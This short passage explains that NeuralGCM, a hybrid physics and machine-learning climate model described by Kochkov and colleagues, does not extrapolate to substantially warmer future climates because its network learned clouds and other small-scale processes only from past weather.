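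Past weather data contain fewer examples of the conditions on a much warmer planet, and building in part of the physics hasn't solved that problem. Kochkov and colleagues report that NeuralGCM doesn't extrapolate to substantially different future climates. The equations in its solver would still hold in those climates, but its network learned to represent clouds and other small-scale processes only from past weather.
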